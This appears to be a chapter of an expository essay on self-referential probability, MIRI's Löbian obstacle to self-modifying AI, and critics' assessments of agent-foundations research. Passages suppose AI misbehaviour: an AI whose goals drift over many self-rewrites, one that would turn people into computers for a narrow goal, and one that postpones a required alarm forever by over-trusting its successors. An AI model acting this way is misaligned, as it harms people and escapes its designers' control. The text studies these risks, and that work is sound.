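The 2013 result keeps probabilities coherent and weakens self-knowledge. In the same year the philosopher Michael Caie proposed the reverse. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, sets out the argument, which concerns a man named Hiro and his credences, the philosophers' word for degrees of belief. Hiro considers this sentence:

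> Hiro's credence in this sentence is not one half or more.

Caie assumes only modest self-knowledge. If Hiro's credence in the sentence is at least 50%, he is more than 50% confident that it is, and if it is lower, he is more than 50% confident that it is lower.

1. Suppose Hiro's credence is below one half. Then he is more than 50% confident that it is below one half. But that is what the sentence states, so his credence in it is above one half, a contradiction.
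2. So his credence is one half or more. Then he is more than 50% confident that it is, and therefore more than 50% confident that the sentence is false.
3. Hiro gives at least 50% to the sentence and more than 50% to its negation, so the total is above 100%.

Caie concluded that a rational person can have incoherent credences. The alternative is that rationality sometimes *requires* people to have poor access to their own beliefs, which Caie found implausible.

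Step 2 fails for a system that satisfies the reflection principle. The system gives the sentence a probability of exactly one half, and it gives exactly one half, not more, to the claim that this probability is at least one half. It violates Caie's assumption, but only when the probability is exactly one half. At least for a machine, this seems a much smaller loss than accepting that a claim and its negation can both be probable. There is little reason to think that a well-designed machine must be able to determine its own probabilities exactly.

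Caie also argued from accuracy. As *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains, James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent one with a better Brier score whatever the world is like. The paper applies this argument to both language models and people. But Joyce's theorem holds the world fixed when comparing credences, whereas Hiro's credence determines whether the sentence is true. The scores below add up the squared errors for the sentence and its negation, so lower is better.

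| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Score if the sentence is false | Score if it is true | Score Hiro would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row beats the first in either fixed world, as Joyce's theorem requires. But if Hiro adopted a credence of 0.25, the sentence would become true and the score would be 1.125. Hiro's best possible score is 0.25, from the incoherent credences in the first row, while the best score from coherent credences is 0.5.

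The philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015. According to Bowen, she showed that Caie's way of measuring accuracy conflicts with his own view that rational people can know their credences, and that it leads to undesirable results for arguments about betting. Those arguments count credences as irrational if a bookmaker can use them to guarantee a profit. With credences of 0.5 and 1, Hiro would pay $1.50 for two bets, exactly one of which pays a dollar. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 aren't safe either if the bookmaker can read them, because the bookmaker would then know that the sentence is false and would sell Hiro only the 50-cent bet that it is true.

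An example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves is a stronger reason to doubt the argument from accuracy. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her lowest expected penalty for inaccuracy is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out, so she can predict them perfectly, and her total penalty is 1, for her error about the first child. If she should hold whichever beliefs get the lowest penalty, then she should deny what she plainly sees.

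Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein respond that we should judge beliefs by how well they fit the world, not by how they change it. This distinction resembles the one between supervised training and reinforcement learning on forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Caie's arithmetic is correct, so a developer who rewarded a model for its total Brier score on a sentence like Hiro's and its negation would be rewarding incoherence. Developers therefore have reason to be careful with the reward, but this gives little reason to think incoherence is rational.

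Campbell-Moore also proposed stating the principle of self-knowledge differently. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, she extends Kripke's construction to probabilities, and some sentences get a range of probabilities instead of a single value. That range may run from 0 to 1. The principle then applies only to *true* statements about one's probabilities. For a paradoxical sentence, neither "my probability is below one half" nor its negation counts as true, so the principle doesn't apply and no contradiction follows. The drawback is that such a sentence doesn't get a full answer, as in Kripke's original theory.

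Bowen calls the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below one half" the Probabilistic Liar, and argues that a rational person should suspend judgement about it. She represents suspended judgement by a set of credences rather than a single credence of 0.5, much as Heitzig represents some forecasts by a set of probabilities.

Suspended judgement brings back the revenge problem, because someone can write a new sentence about which numbers are in the set. Bowen answers that the person's attitude to this sentence should be indeterminate, so that there is no fact about exactly which set represents it. A further sentence can mention that indeterminacy, so Bowen adds another level of indeterminacy, and so on, in a series that resembles Tarski's hierarchy of languages. This may describe human minds reasonably well, since their attitudes are often vague. It is harder to apply to a program, because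 a set of numbers stored in memory is as definite as a single number.

### Rounding, delay and separate graders

The 2013 solution depends on the system's uncertainty about which side of p its probability is on. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano accepted that the system can't make exact statements about its probabilities, and pointed out that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between stored decimal numbers either. But a system that reports its probabilities to two decimal places has no such uncertainty about the report. Consider:

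> The number I report for this sentence is below 0.80.

If the system reports 0.79, the sentence is true and the report is 0.21 too low. If it reports 0.80, the sentence is false and the report is 0.80 too high. Rounding therefore recreates the situation of the ring road with the extra lane. Choosing at random between the two numbers could again make the reports about right on average, but any single report would still be off by at least 0.2.

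The circularity disappears completely if the sentence refers to the system's earlier probability instead of its current one. Suppose a system updates its probabilities once a minute and evaluates the sentence "a minute ago, my probability for this sentence was below 0.8". If the probability began at 0.5, the sentence is true at the first update, so the probability should become 1. At the next update the sentence is false, so it should become 0, and then 1 again. The probability never settles, but it is correct every time because each update depends on a number that is already fixed. The designer only needs to make sure that the system doesn't wait for its probability to settle before it answers.

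A separate grader can easily check a system's report about its own number by looking at the number. But a separate grader can't help with the question "Is your answer to this question wrong?", because no mark for the reply "yes" would be correct, no matter who gives the mark.

The case changes if the question is about the grader's behaviour:

> Will the grader mark your answer to this question wrong?

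| Reply | Grader's mark | Is the reply true? | Is the mark accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | wrong | yes | no |
| yes | right | no | no |
| no | wrong | no | yes |
| no | right | yes | yes |

If the reply is "yes", any mark the grader gives is inaccurate. If the reply is "no", either mark is accurate, so the grader's mark determines whether the system was right. Once the mark is recorded, a second grader can assess both the reply and the mark without difficulty, because both are already fixed.

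Separate graders matter far more for ordinary mistakes than for the liar paradox. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a copy of it will probably mark that answer right, and handling self-reference carefully will not catch the error. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the most elaborate self-improving systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, still depend on outside tests and on criteria that people wrote.

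## Why agent-foundations researchers worked on truth and self-reference

Agent foundations studies the mathematics of idealized reasoning and decision-making for the sake of AI safety. In the early 2010s, researchers in this field at MIRI worked on how a self-improving AI could trust the next version of itself. Such an AI can use outside tests to decide which changes to its code to keep, but the researchers wanted it to have a better reason for trust, because the next version might be far more capable than anything its designers could test. They began studying truth and paradox because of this problem.

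Agent-foundations researchers wanted to understand how an AI could reason reliably about similar agents and its own successors, rather than how a chatbot could handle liar questions. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research agenda as fourteen technical problems, none of which is about answering questions truthfully. Paradox comes up in the problem they call the Löbian obstacle, which is how an agent can become highly confident in agents that reason much as it does "while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference". Soares and Fallenstein also wrote a report, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), on how a self-improving AI can reason reliably about its future versions. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky presented the 2013 result on probabilities as a new approach to building AIs whose successors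 trust as much mathematics as they do.

### An AI that has to approve its successor

In the 2013 MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein explains the obstacle with a toy model of an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. Suppose such an AI controls the gates of a dam and uses a proof system called T. It considers replacing itself with a faster program that also uses T and follows the same rule.

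1. The controller may install the new program only if it can prove, in T, that doing so is safe.
2. It can't work out in advance everything the new program will do, but it knows that the program will open a gate only after proving in T that opening the gate is safe.
3. To conclude that the program will open gates only when that is safe, the controller needs to know that T's proofs about gates are correct.

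So for each gate the controller must prove, in T, a statement of trust:

> If T proves that opening the gate is safe, then opening the gate is safe.

The designers would readily accept this, since they chose T because they trust its proofs. But the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any sentence S, a sufficiently strong system T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T can prove S. The controller can therefore prove the statement of trust only for gates that it could already prove safe to open.

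Soares and Fallenstein point out that if an agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor wouldn't be any smarter, which would defeat the purpose of having one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this idea the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves. An agent has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, without a list of its future actions. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an AI general that must run a whole war and will come up with strategies nobody expected.

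### Löb's theorem and the liar's relatives

The reason for Löb's theorem is close to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "If C is true, then the bridge is safe" seemed to prove that a bridge was safe. Replace "is true" with "T proves", and the sentence becomes

D: "If T proves D, then opening the gate is safe."

Now suppose that T can prove the statement of trust for this gate.

1. Suppose T proves D.
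2. Then T can also prove that it proves D, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation.
3. D and the fact that T proves D together imply that opening the gate is safe, so T proves that too.
4. By the statement of trust, opening the gate is safe.
5. So if T proves D, opening the gate is safe. That is exactly what D states, and T can carry out this whole argument, so T proves D.
6. Since T proves D, it also proves that opening the gate is safe, for the reasons in steps 2 and 3.

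Nobody has looked at the water level. T has proved the gate safe using only its trust in its own proofs about the gate.

Tarski's schema for "true" allows the step from "S is true" to S, and this leads to a paradox. Replacing "true" with "T proves" avoids the paradox as long as T doesn't assume that its own proofs are correct. If a designer made T assume this for every sentence to solve the controller's problem, T would prove every sentence, including "1 = 0" and "opening all the gates during a flood is safe".

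A designer can safely add a more limited assumption. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is correct. T₁ justifies trusting T, though not T₁ itself, and a still stronger system, T₂, justifies trusting T₁. The drawback, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, is that every successor has to use a weaker system than its parent. A controller that starts with T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, and so on for five rewrites. The last version uses T and can't approve another version that uses T. This series of systems resembles Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

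The problem arises even if the controller never rewrites itself. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should believe that its continued existence is valuable. Tomorrow's version of the controller is also a successor, even if its code hasn't changed. If the controller needs a proof that leaving itself in charge overnight is safe, it needs the same statement of trust.

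### How a notion of truth would help

So far the controller has needed a separate statement of trust for each gate. People who trust a proof system usually rely on one general claim, that everything it proves is true. They can argue that the axioms are true and that each rule of inference leads from true sentences to true sentences, so every sentence the system proves is true.

An AI could justify trusting any successor that used the same proof system, however clever the successor's proofs, if the AI's language had a word "true" that covered all the sentences of that language and obeyed Tarski's schema. Tarski's theorem rules out such a word in a classical language, because anyone could use it to write a liar sentence. The liar paradox mattered to MIRI's researchers, though they didn't expect anyone to ask their AI about it, because it explains why the AI lacks a tool it would need to justify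 trusting itself.

Paul Christiano's idea of using probability in place of truth led to the reflection principle. Researchers hoped that an AI obeying the principle could accept a successor that believed just as much mathematics as it did, so that each successor would not have to believe less than the one before.

Yudkowsky's account of the workshop shows how closely the work was tied to this aim. Christiano arrived with the idea, and the four participants spent the week proving that one version after another either couldn't work or wouldn't lead to a self-modifying AI. A promising version emerged a day after the workshop was supposed to end. Yudkowsky thought that without the AI problem to aim at, the week would have produced only more impossibility results.

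At the time, MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and said it seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. Yudkowsky called it a "possible fundamental triumph" over the theorem. Researchers also discussed extending it to set theory, where the assumption that every property defines a set leads to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Christiano suggested that in a probabilistic version, that set would contain itself with probability one half. Yudkowsky warned that the extension to set theory could easily fail.

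Calling the result a "definition of truth" overstates it. The researchers accepted Tarski's theorem in the draft paper, and they had found a substitute for truth that serves some of the same purposes.

Yudkowsky also made clear that the result didn't remove the Löbian obstacle. The group had neither a version of the theory that a computer could run nor a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it, and would need both before anyone could conclude that the obstacle was gone.

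By the 2014 agenda, the outlook was more mixed. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in toy models, but also that many of the obstacles from logic carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. They cite Fallenstein's working paper *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*, whose title refers to what happens when an AI trusts its successors too much. Suppose an AI must sound a test alarm once, with no deadline, and slightly prefers to wait. Today's version trusts tomorrow's version to make sure the alarm sounds, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the next day's version, and the alarm never sounds. A solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to let an AI trust its successors without letting it rely on them in this way.

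### The case for solving this problem first

Fallenstein's argument for working on the obstacle begins with the intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Once an AI is as good as people at AI research, it can improve itself, and the improved version can do so again. Fallenstein expected this to involve many changes, perhaps billions, and expected the AI's final goals to depend on all of them. Most goals would be dangerous in a very powerful machine. An AI whose only goal was to calculate more digits of π would have a reason to turn everything, including people, into computers.

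The next premise is that each rewrite must be extremely safe. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a billion times, with the same independent risk of corrupting its goals each time.

| Risk per rewrite | Chance that all billion rewrites succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% |

Fallenstein says the risk in the first row is low enough for a 99% chance of success, but doesn't have to be that low. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested a statistical tool called a martingale, which can limit the total risk over a very long series of steps by making failures tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where all the risk comes from a single flaw that either exists or doesn't, a billion rewrites are no riskier than one. Fallenstein accepted that this allows somewhat larger risks on some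 steps, but thought most steps would still require extreme confidence.

Experiments can't easily supply that confidence. By the rule of thumb used earlier for rare questions, showing that a risk is below 1 in 100 billion would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the real case. Fallenstein was concerned with whether a rewrite made early on would still have good results after the AI had become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that beforehand.

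Yudkowsky put more weight on this second difficulty in an October 2013 discussion, which the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). The other participants included Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, the researcher Dario Amodei, and Steinhardt. Yudkowsky said that if someone draws a thousand balls from a barrel without a failure, the next draw from the same barrel is very probably fine. But he compared a real attempt after ten thousand successful simulations to a draw from a different barrel. He doubted that statistical testing could justify even 90% confidence in a superintelligent system, and regarded every self-modification as a potentially critical failure.

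The only way Fallenstein knew to become extremely confident in abstract conclusions about situations nobody can test was to prove them and have a computer check the proofs. Soares and Fallenstein put this more cautiously, noting that people often use formal logic when they need very reliable software, such as an autopilot, and that reasoning about dangerous self-modifications "may require something akin to formal verification".

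If all these premises hold, an AI that improves itself safely will be in the same situation as the dam controller. It will need something like proof to evaluate successors that also rely on something like proof, and it won't be able to list their actions beforehand.

### How literally the researchers meant it

Fallenstein expected a realistic AI to be uncertain about most things and to have to reason with probabilities, so it wouldn't prove that its actions would turn out well. It would use proofs to establish how its code would behave on an ideal computer, then use error correction and ordinary probability to deal with real computers, where a cosmic ray can flip a bit.

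The two researchers differed somewhat on how much of the AI needed this treatment. Yudkowsky accepted a conventional vision system trained on data, since it only describes the world, but wanted the greatest rigour in the parts that choose actions and approve changes to the code. Fallenstein expected an AI to prove theorems about all of its parts, though for a vision system the theorem might only be that it always finishes within a certain number of steps.

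Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time and conducted the interview, found this surprising because formal verification took a lot of human labour and scaled badly. Fallenstein replied that future AIs would be better than people at the tedious work, and that designers could give them mathematical intuitions that are easy to turn into formal proofs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin revives part of this idea by proposing that a self-modifying program attach a proof to each modification. Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes the approach worth revisiting.

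Such a proof can avoid the Löbian obstacle if the property is specific enough. For example, if a fixed piece of code blocks any command to open two gates at once, a proof about that code doesn't require trusting the new program's reasoning. Löb's theorem becomes a problem when the controller has to prove that whatever the new program proves about safety is true.

Fallenstein gave another reason to expect the obstacle to matter outside logic. Löb's theorem uses self-reference in a similar way to several other results, including Tarski's theorem and Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will run forever. Similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, so Fallenstein thought the problem was unlikely to disappear by itself when an AI used probabilities.

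Even so, Fallenstein hoped only for "insights that lead to insights" that would eventually help someone build a safe self-improving AI, and called the approach risky because that goal was so far from what anyone knew. The reason to start anyway was that if researchers waited until they knew how advanced AI would work, they might not have enough time left before an intelligence explosion.

Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems because researchers could make progress on them immediately, few others were studying them, and they mattered for safety in particular. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many people already worked on it. They also wanted problems that people couldn't safely hand over to an AI. The question of whether to trust an AI's reasoning about its successors seems a clear example, because anyone who asked an AI to answer it would already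 be trusting its reasoning.

Some of the motives had little to do with the obstacle itself. Muehlhauser said in the 2013 discussion that technical problems attracted very able people more easily than strategy research did, and interested academics more. He also expected to learn things about strategy from trying to design a safe AI that nobody could learn by reflection alone. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing MIRI's results to an ordinary AI project shortly before it succeeded, and meant them for a project that had taken safety seriously from the beginning.

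### A problem that more computing power wouldn't solve

The agenda also contains a weaker argument, which doesn't need billions of rewrites or an AI that relies on proofs. Even with unlimited time and memory, the dam controller couldn't prove the statement of trust for a gate that it couldn't already prove safe. Yet the informal argument for trusting its successor seems sensible: the successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Either people are wrong to find this convincing, or there is a correct form of the argument that nobody has written down. In both cases, we don't fully understand what it means to reason well.

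Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate the value of idealized solutions. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no position on a chessboard makes the next move necessary. Poe had missed a method that Claude Shannon described in 1950. A machine can consider every possible move, every reply to it and so on to the end of the game, then work backward to find the best move. No computer can build the whole tree of moves, but chess programs search parts of it, and without the idea of the whole tree it would be hard to explain why their shortcuts work.

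MIRI wanted a similar description of an agent that can trust its successor, even if no computer could run it. The analogy supports the claim that an idealized solution can be useful long before it is practical, but gives less support to the claim that this particular solution is necessary for safety. Soares and Fallenstein admit that theory has sometimes come after application. They also assume that engineers might build a superintelligent system using methods they don't understand, but would be unlikely to make such a system safe. They want the theory first when mistakes could kill people.

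Later writers separated these lines of argument. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four cases for this kind of research:

- It may simply teach us something useful about AI safety, without being the most important work to do.
- It may make researchers less confused about agents, which they need to be before they can make advanced AI safe. MIRI calls this "deconfusion".
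- It may produce a theory precise enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up.
- It may produce a theory precise enough to predict roughly what *any* agent will do, including one that nobody designed with the theory in mind.

All of these cases except the first are arguments that the research is necessary for making smarter-than-human AI safe. Rice and Manheim found that supporters sometimes used more than one case or left it unclear which they meant. Fallenstein's interview has elements of two cases. The dam controller belongs to the project of building an agent from the ground up, while the hope for insights that lead to further insights is closer to deconfusion.

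Yudkowsky acknowledged that the 2013 truth result was unfinished as a component for an AI that approves its own successors. It was more successful as an attempt to reduce confusion, because it showed how little self-knowledge a system has to give up.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) continue work on the obstacle in *Understanding Trust*, where they study when agents keep their properties over time, which researchers in this field call tiling. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason probabilistically. A controller that reasons this way could install its successor because it expected better results on average, without first proving that all the successor's proofs were correct. Armstrong's observation removed a reason to think that trust was impossible, but it didn't show that an agent's properties would last. Demski and colleagues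 sketch some first results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

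## How critics judged that choice

Several critics of MIRI's choice of problem worked on AI safety themselves and debated the choice publicly with MIRI's researchers. An early exchange took place in the comments on Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013), a post about why theoretical progress often comes decades after the ideas it depends on. Muehlhauser's examples included the 2013 result on probability and truth, which built on ideas from the 1940s.

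Jacob Steinhardt replied that MIRI had oversold the result and that the Löbian obstacle behind it was a poor choice of problem. Christiano, who had the original idea for the result, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance. But Christiano and Fallenstein thought Steinhardt had underrated the problem.

### People trust themselves without proofs

Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well. Someone who sets an alarm relies on getting up the next day without first proving that their reasoning will be sound then. Steinhardt had yet to see an argument that an AI should find this harder. Another commenter added that people extrapolate from experience instead of deducing what they will do, and that an AI could do the same.

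Christiano replied that we still don't understand how people do this, and that no formal framework yet explained how an agent could justify its decisions on the grounds that its beliefs are accurate. He was inclined to think that human reasoning has a natural mathematical description, and if it does, this part was missing. Steinhardt accepted that a human ability can be worth explaining, but thought human reasoning was so far from running into Löb's theorem that the theorem seemed a strange place to start.

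Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the theorem, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Fallenstein considered a computer copy of Steinhardt's brain that tried to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the copy would either fail, by ending up with very different values or no longer working, or think hard about how much confidence each change required and stop well short of a billion changes. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew for a person to become confident enough about most of the changes.

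Fallenstein then asked whether Steinhardt believed that some way of reasoning closer to human thought than to logic would avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt said this was essentially right. Neither had evidence to settle the matter, since nobody had such an AI or a copied brain to observe. But the case for studying the obstacle depends on proofs being the only adequate method, and Fallenstein claimed only to know of no other.

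### Checking a program and trusting its reasoning

Steinhardt's other example came from program analysis, the field that proves facts about what software will do. Rice's theorem implies that no method can determine for every program whether it will behave in a given way, yet engineers still prove useful facts about programs. A commenter who knew the field objected that the theorem constantly causes trouble there, and that researchers therefore restrict themselves to kinds of programs for which it doesn't.

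Steinhardt sketched how an AI might do something similar when replacing the procedure that chooses its actions. It probably can't determine whether an arbitrary replacement would do better in the long run, but it can choose a replacement that is easy to analyse. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever the new procedure might lead from the first to the second. A computer can check every route through such a diagram. More generally, the AI could require a proof that each proposed change is safe. This would exclude changes that are safe but can't be proved safe, which Steinhardt didn't consider much of a restriction.

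Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from this rule and was never meant to get around undecidability. The AI's designers couldn't examine the millionth version in detail, so they would have to rely on the argument that every version accepts only changes it has proved safe. The AI needs the same argument to approve its successors, but Löb's theorem prevents it from making that argument about its own proof system.

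Fallenstein was right about what the obstacle is. A diagram of the successor's possible actions works only if the AI can describe those actions, and the obstacle concerns successors whose actions the AI can't describe. But Steinhardt's proposal raises the practical question of how far an AI could improve using only changes it can check, and nobody in the thread tried to answer it. If an AI could improve a great deal this way, the obstacle would matter much less.

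### The missing example

Steinhardt also complained that MIRI had never produced a concrete example to motivate the work. Fallenstein could describe toy AIs that ran into the obstacle, but not a self-rewriting AI in the real world, because nobody knew how to write down any general AI that could act there.

Another commenter described a test case in which an AI controls a robotic arm in a box that contains cake ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A flawless safety module vetoes any action that has a real chance of pressing the button. The cakes aren't very good, so the designers let the AI rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The commenter asked whether the module would really refuse to let the AI replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

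It wouldn't need to. Both routines sort lists, and the AI can prove this without trusting anyone's judgement. It could even install a much better cake planner, as long as the old safety module still checked every action. The obstacle arises when the AI tries to replace the safety module with a cleverer one whose decisions it can't predict. So this AI could improve a good deal before reaching the obstacle, but it would reach it if the safety module had to become more capable along with the planner.

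### AIs that don't work by proving theorems

In 2016 Open Philanthropy organized a much more thorough review while deciding how much money to give MIRI. It covered five papers and results. The technical advisors were Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

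Of the five pieces, only *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt directly with how a system can reason about systems like itself. The other four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that are too hard to check. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software, and built a version of the chain in which every successor has a slightly weaker proof system than its parent. To allow for n generations, the user assumes that n extremely large sets exist, and each generation uses up one of them.

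Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of this paper. The external reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose proof software that could support a chain of any chosen length, and estimated that about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried their method on a program that updates itself, and they didn't seem to have built the proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need.

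Two of the advisors reviewed the paper's importance for AI safety, and both doubted that the obstacle would matter. One expected future AIs to use logic where it helps but not to work by proving theorems. If theorem-proving AIs did arrive, this reviewer thought designers could solve the problem more easily by making the chain long enough for as many generations as they needed, or by letting the AI improve separate parts of itself as long as each part kept some simple property. The reviewer rated the work "less promising than usual" for safety research.

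The other advisor was more sympathetic and rated it "fairly typical". The advisor saw a real gap in our understanding of how to apply mathematical proof to such systems, and thought that anyone who considered the case obvious probably hadn't engaged with MIRI's argument. But an AI that reasons with probabilities, and judges its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use, would probably not have the problem.

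Soares (2016), then MIRI's director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Soares agreed with most of the sympathetic review and said that MIRI did not intend to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers. Real AIs would rely on heuristics, Soares argued, but a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. MIRI had tried letting an AI improve its parts separately and had quickly found that this didn't help. Soares wrote that a chain of fixed length helps "in a sense" but does not address the underlying problem, which is that the best existing models of abstract reasoning can't handle reasoning about themselves.

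This defends the research fairly well, but it gives up part of the 2013 argument for it. Fallenstein had expected a real self-improving AI to use something very much like formal proofs. For such an AI, a chain a billion generations long would be a practical way to handle a billion rewrites, as the reviewer suggested. A long chain doesn't achieve the aim of understanding self-trust, but research with that aim can't be justified by the need to prove a billion rewrites safe.

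Soares thought most of the disagreement was about other questions. Compared with Open Philanthropy's advisors, he expected it to be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of advanced AI people build first.

### The quality of the results

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One external reviewer said a competent student could derive the main results of a paper on learning from delayed feedback in "a day or two". Another found gaps in that paper's proof, and MIRI later published clarifications.

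Reviewers found the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar technically impressive, so the complaint about quality applied mostly to MIRI's other papers. This paper's main weakness was its doubtful relevance to safety.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers wouldn't be impressed. Soares agreed that neither of the two reviewed papers led by Garrabrant was compelling on its own. One gave a method for respecting the logical relations between mathematical claims, and the other a method for learning statistical patterns among them. The two methods proved hard to combine, and MIRI's attempts led to logical induction, the stock-market algorithm described earlier. The review also covered that result, but MIRI hadn't written it up yet, so only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey assessed it.

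Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* lists Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation, among the people who evaluated MIRI themselves and endorsed it as a good place to donate that winter.

The grants then grew. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy (2019) added about $2.65 million over two years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, given its advisors' opinions, but it saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable. The larger grants therefore don't show that the advisors had changed their minds.

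### Whether a theory of ideal reasoning would apply

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Daniel Dewey (2017) assessed the whole programme of describing ideal reasoning and decision-making, which included work on the Löbian obstacle. Dewey and colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed cases for the programme. They ended up with a simple argument that people who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and that even a minor mistake could be catastrophic.

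Dewey estimated that if the programme reached maturity and little other safety research took place, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe advanced AI. Allowing for other research lowered the estimate to about 10%.

One reason was that Dewey could find no precedent for using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to explain or fix a problem in a real one. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, but it didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. Soares replied in the comments that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, whose theories did help engineers. Soares also cited the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text as an example of an early design decision with lasting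 consequences. Its designers chose the method in the early 1970s, and it still causes security flaws.

Bayes and Shannon are good evidence that basic theory can prove useful, but people remember them because their theories did. Dewey asked whether this particular kind of theory would be useful, and Soares had no example from AI that closely matched it.

Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the programme, though several had taken up other problems that MIRI raised, such as how to specify human values. The best objection to this evidence came from Dewey, who was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance even though few professional philosophers supported it. Dewey blamed their lack of support on social and communication difficulties, but thought this explanation less likely for AI researchers, because Open Philanthropy's advisors had discussed the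 work at length and still weren't persuaded.

The drop from 20% to 10% reflected Dewey's hopes for another approach, based largely on Christiano's writing, in which an AI learns to reason from human examples and feedback. One reader suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano partly agreed, but said that a proposal with code is easier to criticize. He added that many of its problems would eventually come up in MIRI's approach too.

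Dewey still wanted someone to do MIRI's kind of research, because few others would fund it and it might prove more important than it looked. Dewey thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for that purpose.

### Momentum and fitness

The page *Something like realism about rationality* traces its title phrase to the researcher Richard Ngo, who introduced it in September 2018 to name an assumption that seemed to underlie agent foundations. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely just as much on evolutionary fitness, but they can't write a simple formula for it, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought people drawn to agent foundations expected intelligence to be like momentum, and he suspected it was more like fitness.

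If Ngo was right, studying perfect reasoners might reveal little about real ones. For example, an explanation of how a perfect reasoner can trust itself might not apply to any machine people build.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations, replied that rationality probably was more like fitness, but that this was no reason to stop studying it, since biologists still want a theory of evolution. Ngo wasn't sure whether biologists could have found one by analysing extreme cases of fitness, though Thomas Malthus's work on long-term population growth might count as an example. He thought studying how intelligent systems work was a more promising way to understand intelligence than studying perfect reasoners. Demski had some sympathy with this but thought it unfair to logical induction, which was meant to describe reasoners with limited computing power.

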